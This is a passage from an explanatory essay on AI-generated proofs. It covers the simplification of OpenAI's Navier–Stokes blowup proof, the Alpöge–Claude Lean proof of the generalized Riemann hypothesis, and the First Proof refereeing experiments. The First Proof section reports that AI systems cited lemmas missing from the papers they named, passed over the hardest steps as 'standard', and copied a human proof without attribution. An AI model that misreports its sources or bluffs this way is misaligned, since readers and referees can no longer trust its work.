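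On 27 November, 80 days after OpenAI's release, Lei and Ren (2026) posted *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, which proves the whole theorem in about 117 pages before the appendices. They keep two of OpenAI's ideas, which are restoring the five totals and matching the missing push with positive amounts of two families of ripples, but replace much of the rest.

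OpenAI built the vortex by adding an infinite series of ever smaller corrections, while Lei and Ren construct an exact one in finitely many steps. They also choose a different flow outside the ring, in which the fluid moves along the axis as well as around it. Balancing the energies of these two motions makes three stages of the original construction unnecessary. In OpenAI's proof, each round of corrections to the ripples deals with the error left by the previous one. Lei and Ren replace these rounds with the single problem of finding a set of ripples that a certain procedure leaves unchanged. They prove that such a set exists by showing that the procedure always brings any two candidates closer together.

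This answers much of Gómez-Serrano's complaint. Lei and Ren identify the two main ideas of the proof and show that several other parts were not essential by doing without them. On Avigad's account of understanding as a set of abilities, people who can rebuild a proof with different components understand it. Lei and Ren's proof is still far too long for most mathematicians to read, and nobody has reduced it to a few pages as Sawin and others did with the unit distance proof.

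They also prove that the outside force can be as small as one likes if the fluid is already moving in a suitable way, which makes the force look less contrived. This is possible because OpenAI's force fades away near the breakdown. If one starts the clock shortly before the breakdown, when the fluid near the axis is already spinning fast, and enlarges the flow to ordinary size, the remaining force is tiny. The theorem of Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol still means that a flow of this kind needs some outside force.

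Experts digested the proof of Problem 1196 in three weeks, and the unit distance proof came with a short human version. The Navier–Stokes proof took longer to digest, more because it was long and poorly explained than because it relied on an idea too strange for people to follow. Once Lei and Ren had a readable version, they simplified it in little more than three weeks.

### An extension of human theory, or a new idea?

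Soon after the announcement, Gamburd (2026) argued in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that the machine had extended a human theory. He ranks proofs on a staircase by how much of them a human mind has followed. The four-colour theorem is on a low step, because people devised its strategy. The proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster is higher, but Buckmaster could still explain it in conversation. OpenAI's proof is one step above that. In Gamburd's words, its strategy was "assembled by the machine, from a human program", at a scale that no author could have supervised.

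Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, worries most that the next step will be proofs so long and tangled that nobody could read them in a lifetime. He expects such proofs because AI companies train models on the verdict of a proof checker, which doesn't reward readability. He wrote that the gap between what mathematicians could certify and what they understood had been zero for three centuries and was now 166 pages and 616,000 lines. That gap has since largely closed for this theorem, as one would expect if its machine-produced proof were still one that people could read.

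The essay also reports a test proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak. A machine with no outside data or theory would be asked whether a conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan's, whose known proof relies on a great deal of theory, is true. Sarnak expects the machine to fail, both on this conjecture and on most theorems whose proofs depend on such theories. He expects provers to extend the theories people have made, much as chess programs extended human chess theory.

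OpenAI's agents do not come close to meeting Sarnak's conditions, since their model had learned from the literature and they could look things up. But no mathematician would meet those conditions either. Wiles could not have proved Fermat's Last Theorem without the theories of modular forms and elliptic curves that others had built. Sarnak's test measures whether a machine could recreate a whole body of theory, so it gives little evidence about whether a proof that uses existing theory contains a new idea.

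Armstrong thinks the machine found something people would not have thought of but can understand. Comparing the three methods supports him on the mechanism. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had worked on forced breakdown for years, and Buckmaster was an expert on convex integration, yet their published work shows no sign of a vortex kept going by ripples that feed on it. Every ingredient was available, but the proof also needed a vortex whose missing push the ripples could supply, and ripples that would grow at the right time and then die away.

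His claim is weaker if it means that people would not have found a proof of the theorem. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. On 7 September, the day before OpenAI published its proof, Tao wrote that completing the work of Alpöge and Buckmaster in the near future looked very feasible. Opinion had changed quickly, however. In June, Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* had reported a new theorem suggesting that the leading approach, which searches for singular flows with specialised AI, might be nowhere near a solution.

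So human mathematicians would probably have settled statement C before long by another mechanism. The model contributed a particular way of making a fluid break down. Gowers suggested testing machine mathematics by asking whether a proof's methods are surprising at first but come to seem natural. Gamburd noted that nobody had yet applied this test to the 166-page proof. Lei and Ren's work is the first real evidence, and it suggests that the proof partly passes. The two ideas they kept are natural once their purpose is clear, but much of the machinery around them was unnecessary.

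It is still unclear whether the mechanism is useful elsewhere. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could produce new tools for complicated flows, and eventually better models of turbulence. The proof without a force does not use OpenAI's vortex, and so far the vortex has mostly led to work on the same theorem.

In his post of 20 November, Tao listed three new results from most to least digested. The proof that the Euler equations can blow up without a force came first, because it was written for human readers. The Navier–Stokes proof without a force came second, because its strategy was clear but it still needed a proper write-up. The third was a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which existed only as Lean code.

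## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The third result on Tao's list, the generalized Riemann hypothesis, includes Bernhard Riemann's original hypothesis about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge proved both with Anthropic's model Claude.

### Counting primes

There are 78,498 primes below one million. Primes become rarer in a regular way as numbers grow. Near a large number *t*, about one number in log *t* is prime, where log is the natural logarithm, so near one million about one in 14 is prime. Adding up these chances for all the numbers below one million gives the standard estimate of about 78,628, which is 130 too high.

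The Riemann hypothesis limits how large such errors can be. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if it is true, the estimate for the number of primes below *x* is off by less than √*x* log *x*/8π whenever *x* is at least 2,657. When *x* is one million, this bound is 1,000 × 13.8/25.1, or about 550. When *x* is one trillion, it is about 1.1 million. There are 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the actual error is 38,263. Without assuming the hypothesis, nobody had proved that the error eventually stays below *x* to any fixed power less than 1, even *x*^0.999.

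Calculation alone could not settle the question, and plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis is solved, what changes?* gives a good example of why. The standard estimate of the number of primes is too high everywhere anyone has checked, up to 10¹⁹, yet mathematicians have proved that it is sometimes too low, with the first known case near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

Riemann studied the primes through the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + …. As *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains, every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so the sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*^(−*s*)), for each prime *p*. Multiplying the factors for 2 and 3 gives the terms for 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 and every other number with no prime factors besides 2 and 3.

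Riemann extended the function to complex numbers *s* and found that its zeros, where ζ(*s*) = 0, determine the errors in the estimate. Apart from some harmless zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, each zero contributes a wave whose height grows like *x^β*, where *β* is the zero's real part. These other zeros come in pairs with real parts on either side of 1/2, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. When *x* is one trillion, the partner's wave would be about 16 times as high as if its real part were 1/2. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part exactly 1/2, which keeps the waves as low as possible.

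Dirichlet L-functions describe the distribution of primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, as the zeta function does for all primes. Below one million, 19,617 primes end in 1, 19,665 in 3, 19,621 in 7 and 19,593 in 9. The generalized Riemann hypothesis for these functions implies that such counts stay nearly as close to equal as the count of all primes stays to its predicted value.

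### The attempt that failed

Claude had already failed to prove the hypothesis once, in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic asked an unreleased research version to try. That version did prove a new result about how many zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, where the real part is 1/2.

G. H. Hardy showed in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the critical line, and Atle Selberg showed in 1942 that a positive share of them do. The best proven share had since reached 41.6%. *Anthropic's Unreleased Claude Model Achieves Breakthrough on Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Claude raised it to 67.2%, using 60 sub-agents and 31 million tokens. That token count is about one four-thousandth of what OpenAI's agents wrote while working on Navier–Stokes.

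Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* rightly pointed out that this brought a proof of the hypothesis no closer. Even if 100% of the zeros were shown to lie on the line, there could be exceptions, because infinitely many zeros can still make up 0% of the total. A single zero off the line would produce a wave that the hypothesis rules out.

Anthropic says that Claude recommended having a human number theorist check its findings. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman worked through them, and another colleague, Eric Easley, formalized the result with Claude. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then confirmed the result with a different, more intuitive argument and later learned something new about how primes are distributed. Lamzouri compared Claude to big machines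 that pull a treasure out of an archaeological site. People dig carefully, he said, because they want to understand how the treasure came to be buried there.

The figure of 67.2% has been out of date since November, when a proof showed that every zero is on the critical line. Lamzouri's method may still be useful for other functions whose zeros nobody has located.

### Who supplied what

Alpöge describes the November proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his four-page announcement at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

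Stepanov worked on a version of the hypothesis for curves. For an elliptic curve, the number *a_p* from the work on murmurations is the difference between *p* + 1 and the number of points modulo *p*, and it lies between −2√*p* and 2√*p*. This bound is the Riemann hypothesis for these curves, another case in which the error is about the square root of the count. Helmut Hasse proved it in the 1930s, and André Weil extended it to all curves in the 1940s. In 1969 Stepanov found a far more elementary proof for many curves.

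Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial for which every solution of an equation is a repeated root, just as 3 is a root of (*x* − 3)⁵ five times over. A polynomial of degree 1,200 has at most 1,200 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root 100 times over, there are at most 12 solutions. The number of repeats is called the multiplicity, and for a given degree, a higher multiplicity gives a better bound.

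Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated roots, because they are also roots of the derivative. Primes are whole numbers, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so Alpöge and Claude had to find a substitute for multiplicity.

Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's large release, with a determinant from that release. He recognised it as Stepanov's argument without the multiplicity. He then had a simplified setting that combined two quite different ideas, one of them new, and he says he guided the work to the right analogue for the primes. This led him and Claude to theta lifts. An automorphic form is a highly symmetric function, such as the modular forms behind murmurations, and a theta lift is a standard way of turning an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another. In the proof, a chain of lifts serves as the multiplicity,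 with each lift counting as one repeat. Claude suggested that for a sum over the primes up to *X*, the chain should contain √*X* lifts, so a thousand for a sum up to one million. Stepanov's proofs also use a multiplicity of about the square root of the prime.

By 16 November, 41 days after the timeline begins, they had proved the generalized hypothesis. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote. He also admitted that he had little mastery of the automorphic forms used in the later part of the proof, so at that stage he relied on Claude's technical knowledge and on Lean.

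Alpöge says the simplified setting "led us to examine" chains of lifts, and credits Claude specifically with their length. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reads the announcement more broadly, as crediting Claude with the whole idea of the chain. On Alpöge's account, he chose the approach, Claude found a decisive step and many others, and an idea from a rival company's model prompted the work. He was a participant describing his own employer's product within days of finishing, though he gives more credit than he takes.

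The proof surprised nearly everyone who had made a forecast. Mowshowitz notes that a week earlier the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was still 2035. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls that in October Tao said that AI still could not touch the problem, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. In March, Tao had said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas.

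Zador, who is not a mathematician, argues that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics and resembles the brute force with which the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The first claim fits what is known so far, but it leaves out the other half of Tao's prediction, a new connection between areas. Using theta lifts in place of Stepanov's multiplicity looks very much like one. The chess comparison is weaker, because the code's extreme length reflects how the argument was written down, not how many alternatives Claude searched.

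### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Alpöge published the announcement and the Lean code. He called the timing horrible and said the cynical explanation was false. The archive had 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with almost no comments. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the archive was longer than all the Lean code people had ever written.

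There was no paper. Alpöge wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting it would have been inappropriate. Three days later he admitted that this figure was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the document had about 60,000 pages. Alpöge said he had worked from the Lean code and made the document as long as he could, since he could not produce anything readable anyway. He also bet that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary.

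The Lean community certified the proof the next day. A person reading one line a second without sleep would need more than six months to read the code. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker checked the whole exported proof in less than 28 minutes.

The vetted statement in Lean's library covers only the original hypothesis. The release supplied its own statement for the Dirichlet L-functions, and people still had to read it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what each clause of that statement excludes. Some of these functions have a column of zeros with real part exactly 0, which the hypothesis does not concern. The statement would therefore be false if it covered all zeros with real part from 0 to 1 inclusive. The release correctly limits it to zeros with real part strictly between 0 and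 1.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a proof written by a person, Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on the problem for more than a decade and said he was far from ready. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Mathematicians could at least read Masullo's argument, but it did not settle the hypothesis.

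### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers began trying to shrink the code at once. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that they found the final argument took up only 6.6% of it. The rest built the tools the argument needed, many of them established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Deleting everything the theorems did not use would have saved at most about 8%, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

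On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted a complete rewrite. It came in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000 lines with notes. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, while the compact edition takes one to two hours on a good desktop computer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it proves the same five theorems and that six checkers accept it.

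The original proof's 17 million lines were about 220 times as many as the compact edition's 76,000. The final argument alone had taken more than a million lines, about 15 times the length of the entire compact edition, so the savings must have come from the core of the proof as well as from the tools around it. The original proof used nearly all of its lines, but few of them were necessary, so its length had little to do with how much mathematics it contained.

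The ratio exaggerates the improvement, however. Alpöge says he had not had time to look for shorter arguments before he released the first version, and the compact edition aims for the fewest possible lines, which a programmer can partly achieve by putting more code on each line. The ratio of the original to the readable edition, about 57 to 1, is a fairer comparison. Jay uses the claim of 250,000 pages to estimate that the compact edition corresponds to under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. With the true figure of 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because the two versions of the code are not equally dense.

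A shorter formal proof is easier to search for ideas, and many specialists will presumably start with the readable edition, but it is still not an explanation. The induction that adds up the odd numbers takes two lines, and a reader can check both without seeing why the sum is always a square. Nothing in the 76,000 lines marks which few hundred contain the new idea and which only set up well-known theory. The original proof of the unit distance result was already short enough to read, but people still simplified it because they wanted to know which parts mattered.

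### What specialists could explain by December

On 1 December, eleven days after the proof's release, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear Jack Thorne explain it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Thorne is an expert on the link between automorphic forms and Galois representations, which describe symmetries among the solutions of equations. Both are central to the hardest part of the argument.

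By then specialists knew the outline. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), a guide by a group reading the code, divides it into three steps.

The first step concerns a sum over prime powers. Each power *n* of a prime *p* contributes log *p*, the same weight as in the proof of Problem 1196, multiplied by *y*/*n* − 1, where *y* is the upper limit. For *y* = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is 9.114. A smooth formula, *y* log *y* − (1 + *γ*)*y* + log 2π with *γ* ≈ 0.577, gives 9.092. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the gap between the two can be at most about 0.046√*y*, or 0.146 here. The proof combines many such sums and shows that the gap stays below a bound only slightly higher than √*x* for every *x* in certain windows. Each window runs from some number *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), and *Y* can be as large as one likes. The bound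 comes from the chains of theta lifts.

The second step rules out zeros to the right of the critical line. Such a zero would add a wave that eventually grows taller than the upper bound. The proof needs no matching lower bound, because the wave would exceed the upper bound at one of its crests. Even the slowest wave, from the lowest zero, repeats each time *x* grows by about 56%, so a window from 10,000 to one million contains about ten crests. The combined sums are chosen so that a zero's contribution cannot cancel out.

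The third step uses the symmetry of the zeros about the critical line. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left, so they are all on it.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the ceiling. The second and third steps are well understood, and the group separately checked in Lean that the ceiling implies the hypothesis, so a number theorist can accept that part without reading the rest of the code.

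Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, tried to explain the ceiling in the language of classical number theory, with help from Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini. His first draft, dated the day after the release, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The second draft works out the simplest case in full and deduces the hypothesis from the ceiling, but it reduces the ceiling to thirteen further statements. It proves none of these outright, and for some it relies on the Lean code. The thirteen statements show fairly exactly what was known but not understood in late November. Rubinstein could say what had to be true at each point, but for the hardest points his draft had no argument that a person could follow.

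According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all the areas involved, which helps explain why one expert cannot simply read the proof. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

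Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years, while Alpöge expects massive simplifications almost immediately. The rewrite of 25 November supports Alpöge on length, but it is little guide to how long people will need to grasp the ideas. The earlier cases suggest being patient. Two weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, specialists also said they had learned very little from it, and a simplified proof followed within three months. The Riemann proof uses more kinds of mathematics and, unlike the Navier–Stokes proof, came without even a few pages explaining how it works.

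### What a bare answer settles

Tao regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, but for many purposes the answer alone is enough. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these became unconditional on 20 November, without anyone needing to understand the new proof.

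Gary Miller's test for prime numbers, published in 1976, is a good example. If 2047 were prime, raising any smaller positive number to the power 2046 and dividing by 2047 would leave remainder 1. Raising it to half that power, 1023, would leave either 1 or 2046, because modulo a prime only these two have squares that leave 1. With 2 as the base, the remainder is 1, because 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves 1 and 1023 is a multiple of 11, so 2047 passes. With 3 as the base, the remainder is 1565, which proves that 2047 is not prime. It is 23 × 89. If the power can be halved more than once, the test checks each of the halved powers in turn.

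A prime passes for every base, and a composite number fails for some base, so to be certain that a number is prime, one has to know how many bases to try. Miller proved that a small number is enough if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, and Eric Bach later showed, under the same hypothesis, that the bases up to 2(log *n*)² suffice. For a number with 100 digits, this means about 106,000 bases, whereas trial division could take up to 10⁵⁰ steps.

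The hypothesis matters because the bases for which a composite number *n* passes the test all belong to a family that is closed under multiplication but leaves out some numbers that share no factor with *n*. If all the small primes belonged to the family, every product of small primes would too. If the generalized hypothesis is true, the primes are spread so evenly among the possible remainders that a small one must fall outside the family, and using that prime as the base shows that *n* is composite. The argument depends only on the primes being spread this way, not on why they are.

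Before November, a number that passed for all those bases was known to be prime only on the assumption that the hypothesis held. Now it is certain to be prime, because Miller's proof requires the hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions, the case that Alpöge and Claude proved.

The practical gain is small, because programmers already had reliable tests that did not depend on the proof. In 1980 Michael Rabin showed that a random base exposes a composite number at least three times out of four, so a composite number survives 20 random bases less than once in a trillion tries. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a test that is both certain and reasonably fast without any unproved assumption. The proof is still a theoretical improvement, because the running time of Miller's test grows roughly like (log *n*)⁴, compared with about (log *n*)⁶ for the best proven version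 of the 2002 method.

Other consequences are more surprising. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to an elementary claim, that the sum of the divisors of *n* is less than *e^γ n* log log *n* for every *n* above 5,040, where *γ* is the same constant as before. The inequality just fails at 5,040, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the formula gives about 19,237. Before the new proof, no one knew whether it failed for any larger *n*. Volunteers combined the proof with an existing formalization of Robin's theorem and verified the result in Lean, so 5,040 is the last exception.

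For the most part, number theorists already believed the hypothesis and hoped a proof would give them a new method for their own research, which explains why so many of them are disappointed with the code alone. But an unreadable proof is as useful as a beautiful one to someone who only uses a theorem conditional on the hypothesis.

Without an understanding of the proof, the result helps only where a theorem assumes precisely what Alpöge and Claude proved. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that 1/7 = 0.142857… repeats every six digits, the longest possible period for 7, while 1/13 = 0.076923… also repeats every six, though twelve would be possible. Emil Artin conjectured in 1927 that infinitely many primes have the longest possible period. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967, assuming the Riemann hypothesis for the zeta functions of certain number fields. Those functions are not Dirichlet L-functions,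 so Hooley's theorem remains conditional. Alpöge expects the method to extend to what he calls the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, a name that usually covers these functions, but the theorems he has released do not. A person or a model will have to adapt the argument, and the 17 million lines won't help with that until someone understands how the proof works.

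## Two experiments on the quality of AI proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes and unit distance proofs are famous because they worked, so they are poor evidence of how often AI systems fail or what their ordinary proofs are like. The public hears about successes but not failures, which Tao calls reporting bias, and announcements often leave out how many attempts a model made and what they cost. OpenAI's October release was more open than most because it gave the number of problems the model had tried, but Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the 372 results came with the prompts used. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

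Adamczewski and Bloom avoided most of these faults in their test on 68 Erdős problems by giving every system the same problems and the same budget. They admit that this cannot deal with contamination, where a model may have read the solution, or much of it, during training. Solutions range from repeating a published proof to recombining known techniques, which is legitimate research, and it is often hard to tell where a solution lies between the two. Their test also required proofs in Lean, which a program accepts or rejects without regard to whether anyone could learn from them.

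In 2026, First Proof asked specialists to referee AI solutions to unpublished research problems, and a team in Beijing compared AI proofs of Euclid's propositions with Euclid's own.

### Ten unpublished problems

In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved all ten but never posted the answers, which they kept encrypted. Anyone could work on the problems for a week, and nobody enforced rules or graded the results. The only verdict on correctness was the rough consensus of mathematicians who discussed the solutions informally online. The entries were also hard to compare. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it had entered the best of a few attempts, chosen by people.

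*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test. Each contributor supplied a problem with a proof of at most eight pages, and recorded in advance what was new in the proof and how long it had taken to find. The organisers then tried the problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes each. They dropped two problems whose answers followed quickly from published work, and these models solved none of the ten problems that went into the test.

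Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a public model many times to split up a problem, try ideas and check the results. One harness came from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one from a UCLA team that included Tao, and one from a Princeton team. The organisers ran all four systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help.

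Thirty experts refereed the solutions, two or three per solution, without knowing which system had written each one. They commented on novelty, exposition and citations, but gave most weight to correctness. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however badly written. According to Nature, no earlier test had combined research-level problems, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

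### Grades and costs

The organisers published the results in June 2026. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
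| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one problem because OpenAI's service kept returning errors. That explains why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" problems. The Princeton team reported that a timing fault corrupted Momus's run.

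Nature wrote that the models had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. But no mathematicians took the test, and hardly anyone could solve six problems from different fields in a day. Each contributor had solved only one of the problems, usually in their own speciality.

The harnesses cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, while ChatGPT cost about $12. Each passing solution cost $531 with ProofCouncil and $23 with ChatGPT, so most of the extra money bought one more correct answer.

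The time a problem had taken people was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months of serious effort on the problem behind Problem 6, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. Larry Guth thought he had spent about two weeks, at a third of his working time, on his own problem, which concerns how maps between four-dimensional boxes stretch areas. No system made substantial progress on it.

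### A new argument and two missing lemmas

The referees judged some of the solutions original. Problem 5 was about an equation for a string that is shaken by random noise and pushed sharply wherever it crosses zero. The question was whether the string can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. Three specialists needed four to five weeks to prove that it cannot. ProofCouncil proved this by a different route, obtaining a somewhat stronger result along the way, and all three referees called the proof essentially flawless.

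Problem 3 produced both a new argument and a typical failure. A player divides a stake of 1 among several coins, in any proportions. Each coin lands heads with probability *p*, and the player gets back the shares placed on coins that land heads, so the average return is *p*. The problem is to find the values of *p* for which the chance of getting back at least *p* is at least *p*, however the player divides the stake. If *p* = 0.4 and the player makes three equal shares, at least two coins must land heads. The chance of that is only 0.352, so 0.4 is not one of these values.

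The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, had proved that every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works. Their main step was to notice a link with an old conjecture of Manickam, Miklós and Singhi about lists of numbers with a nonnegative total. For eight numbers, the conjecture is that at least seven pairs must also have a nonnegative total. The list of one 7 and seven −1s has exactly seven such pairs, the ones that contain the 7.

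None of the three stronger systems found this link. ProofCouncil proved that *p* = 1/*k* works for every whole number *k*, and that *p* = 2/*k* works when *k* is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every other *p* between 1/3 and 1. The referees considered this novel. The UCLA system and ChatGPT claimed much more, but their proofs relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the published papers they cited. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas, and even a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's is an open conjecture.

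### Hurried steps and borrowed ideas

Abouzaid and colleagues report that in many solutions, the systems worked through routine steps in meticulous detail and then passed quickly over the hardest one, often by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that didn't contain the claim. On Guth's problem, ChatGPT attributed essentially the statement it had to prove to one of Guth's earlier papers, which doesn't contain it. Some errors were harder to see. In Problem 5, ChatGPT cited a theorem that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, a mistake they say a non-expert would struggle to find.

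Solutions also often failed to credit earlier work, even when they were correct. Problem 2 was about Möbius bands, made by joining the ends of a paper strip after a half twist. Richard Schwartz had proved several years earlier that a strip 1 unit wide must be more than √3 (about 1.73) units long to form one. For First Proof he restated the question for surfaces made of triangles that can change shape within certain limits, so that a solver could not simply quote his theorem. He wrote in advance that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve this version fairly quickly, but that someone without it might work for years.

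Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. Two of them even copied his labels for the parts of the figure, without citing his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human who submitted such a solution could have been accused of plagiarism. Melanie Matchett Wood had raised this problem about the unit distance proof, where nobody could be sure which papers the model had drawn on. Here the copied labels show that the two systems drew on his paper.

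The correct solutions could also be hard to learn from. One referee found that ChatGPT's solution to Problem 6 followed the human strategy with "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Problem 7 was in topology, where mathematicians expect diagrams, and no system drew one.

### The third batch

First Proof ran another test in October 2026, with five systems and problems whose solutions took up to 12 pages. The best results were much better than before, and every problem had at least one correct solution. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running alone, solved seven. The Astra run cost $36. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra among other models, cost $1,888, so its two additional correct answers cost over $900 each.

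The scoring had changed to discourage bluffing. A wrong answer could score as low as −1, a blank scored 0, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the other systems' results. MerLean, another harness built on OpenAI's models, solved four problems. Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five and solved three of the five it answered. Humanize, the first entry built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), solved none.

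First Proof counts two more correct answers than in June for both ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model. The comparison credits ProofCouncil with the June problem it never submitted. Ten different problems are too few to measure progress precisely, but the improvement fits other developments that summer.

In First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, which makes it easier to see that they had not improved together. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. ProofCouncil raised that to seven and was right nine times out of ten, but about a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition. First Proof plans another batch for January 2027.

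### What a person supplies with the problem

Every problem in First Proof came from someone who already had a solution. A system therefore started with information that researchers usually lack. Someone had already made the question precise and judged it worth asking, and it had an answer a few pages long. If the problem began with "prove that", the wording also revealed that the statement was true. Gowers measures a problem's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to solve it, and these are valuable hints.

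A question can also contain most of the new mathematics. Sucharit Sarkar's Problem 7 defined a new kind of space, built from the ways of pairing up the letters of a word, and asked whether it can always shrink to a point. Sarkar wrote in advance that the novelty lay in the definition, and that the properties of the space were fairly easy to work out once one understood it. This was the only problem in the second batch that all four systems solved. In Problem 3, by contrast, the main novelty was the link to another conjecture, and the systems had to find that link themselves. Two problems are weak evidence, but they suggest that a high score can partly reflect creative work a person did before the test.

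### Euclid's propositions, proved again

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, chose much easier mathematics so that they could compare proofs in detail. They had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Euclid starts from five postulates, such as that one can draw a line between any two points, and five common notions, such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. He adds 132 definitions and builds up to the five regular solids. Thomas Heath's English translation records which postulates, common notions, definitions and earlier propositions each of Euclid's proofs uses.

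Claude Opus 4.6 proved the whole set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each proved it once. A separate agent worked on each proposition. It received the statement and the material it was allowed to cite, but not Euclid's proof, and had to list every item it used. The models almost certainly knew Euclid's proofs from training.

Li and colleagues measured the similarity of two proofs by dividing the number of items both proofs use by the number at least one uses. If one proof uses items A, B and C and the other uses B, C and D, they share two of four items and score 0.5. Two Opus proofs of the same proposition scored 0.68 on average, while an Opus proof and Euclid's scored 0.37.

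The models relied much more on basic material than Euclid did. Definitions, postulates and common notions make up about 13% of the citations in Euclid's proofs, and the rest are to earlier propositions. The basic share was about 40% for Opus and 47% for Astra. Opus's citations also reached further back in the book, by 111 places on average compared with 86 for Euclid's. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". When Opus's route really differed from Euclid's, nearly half of the items that only Opus cited were ones that Euclid's proof depends on indirectly. Telling Astra to prefer later, established results made almost no difference.

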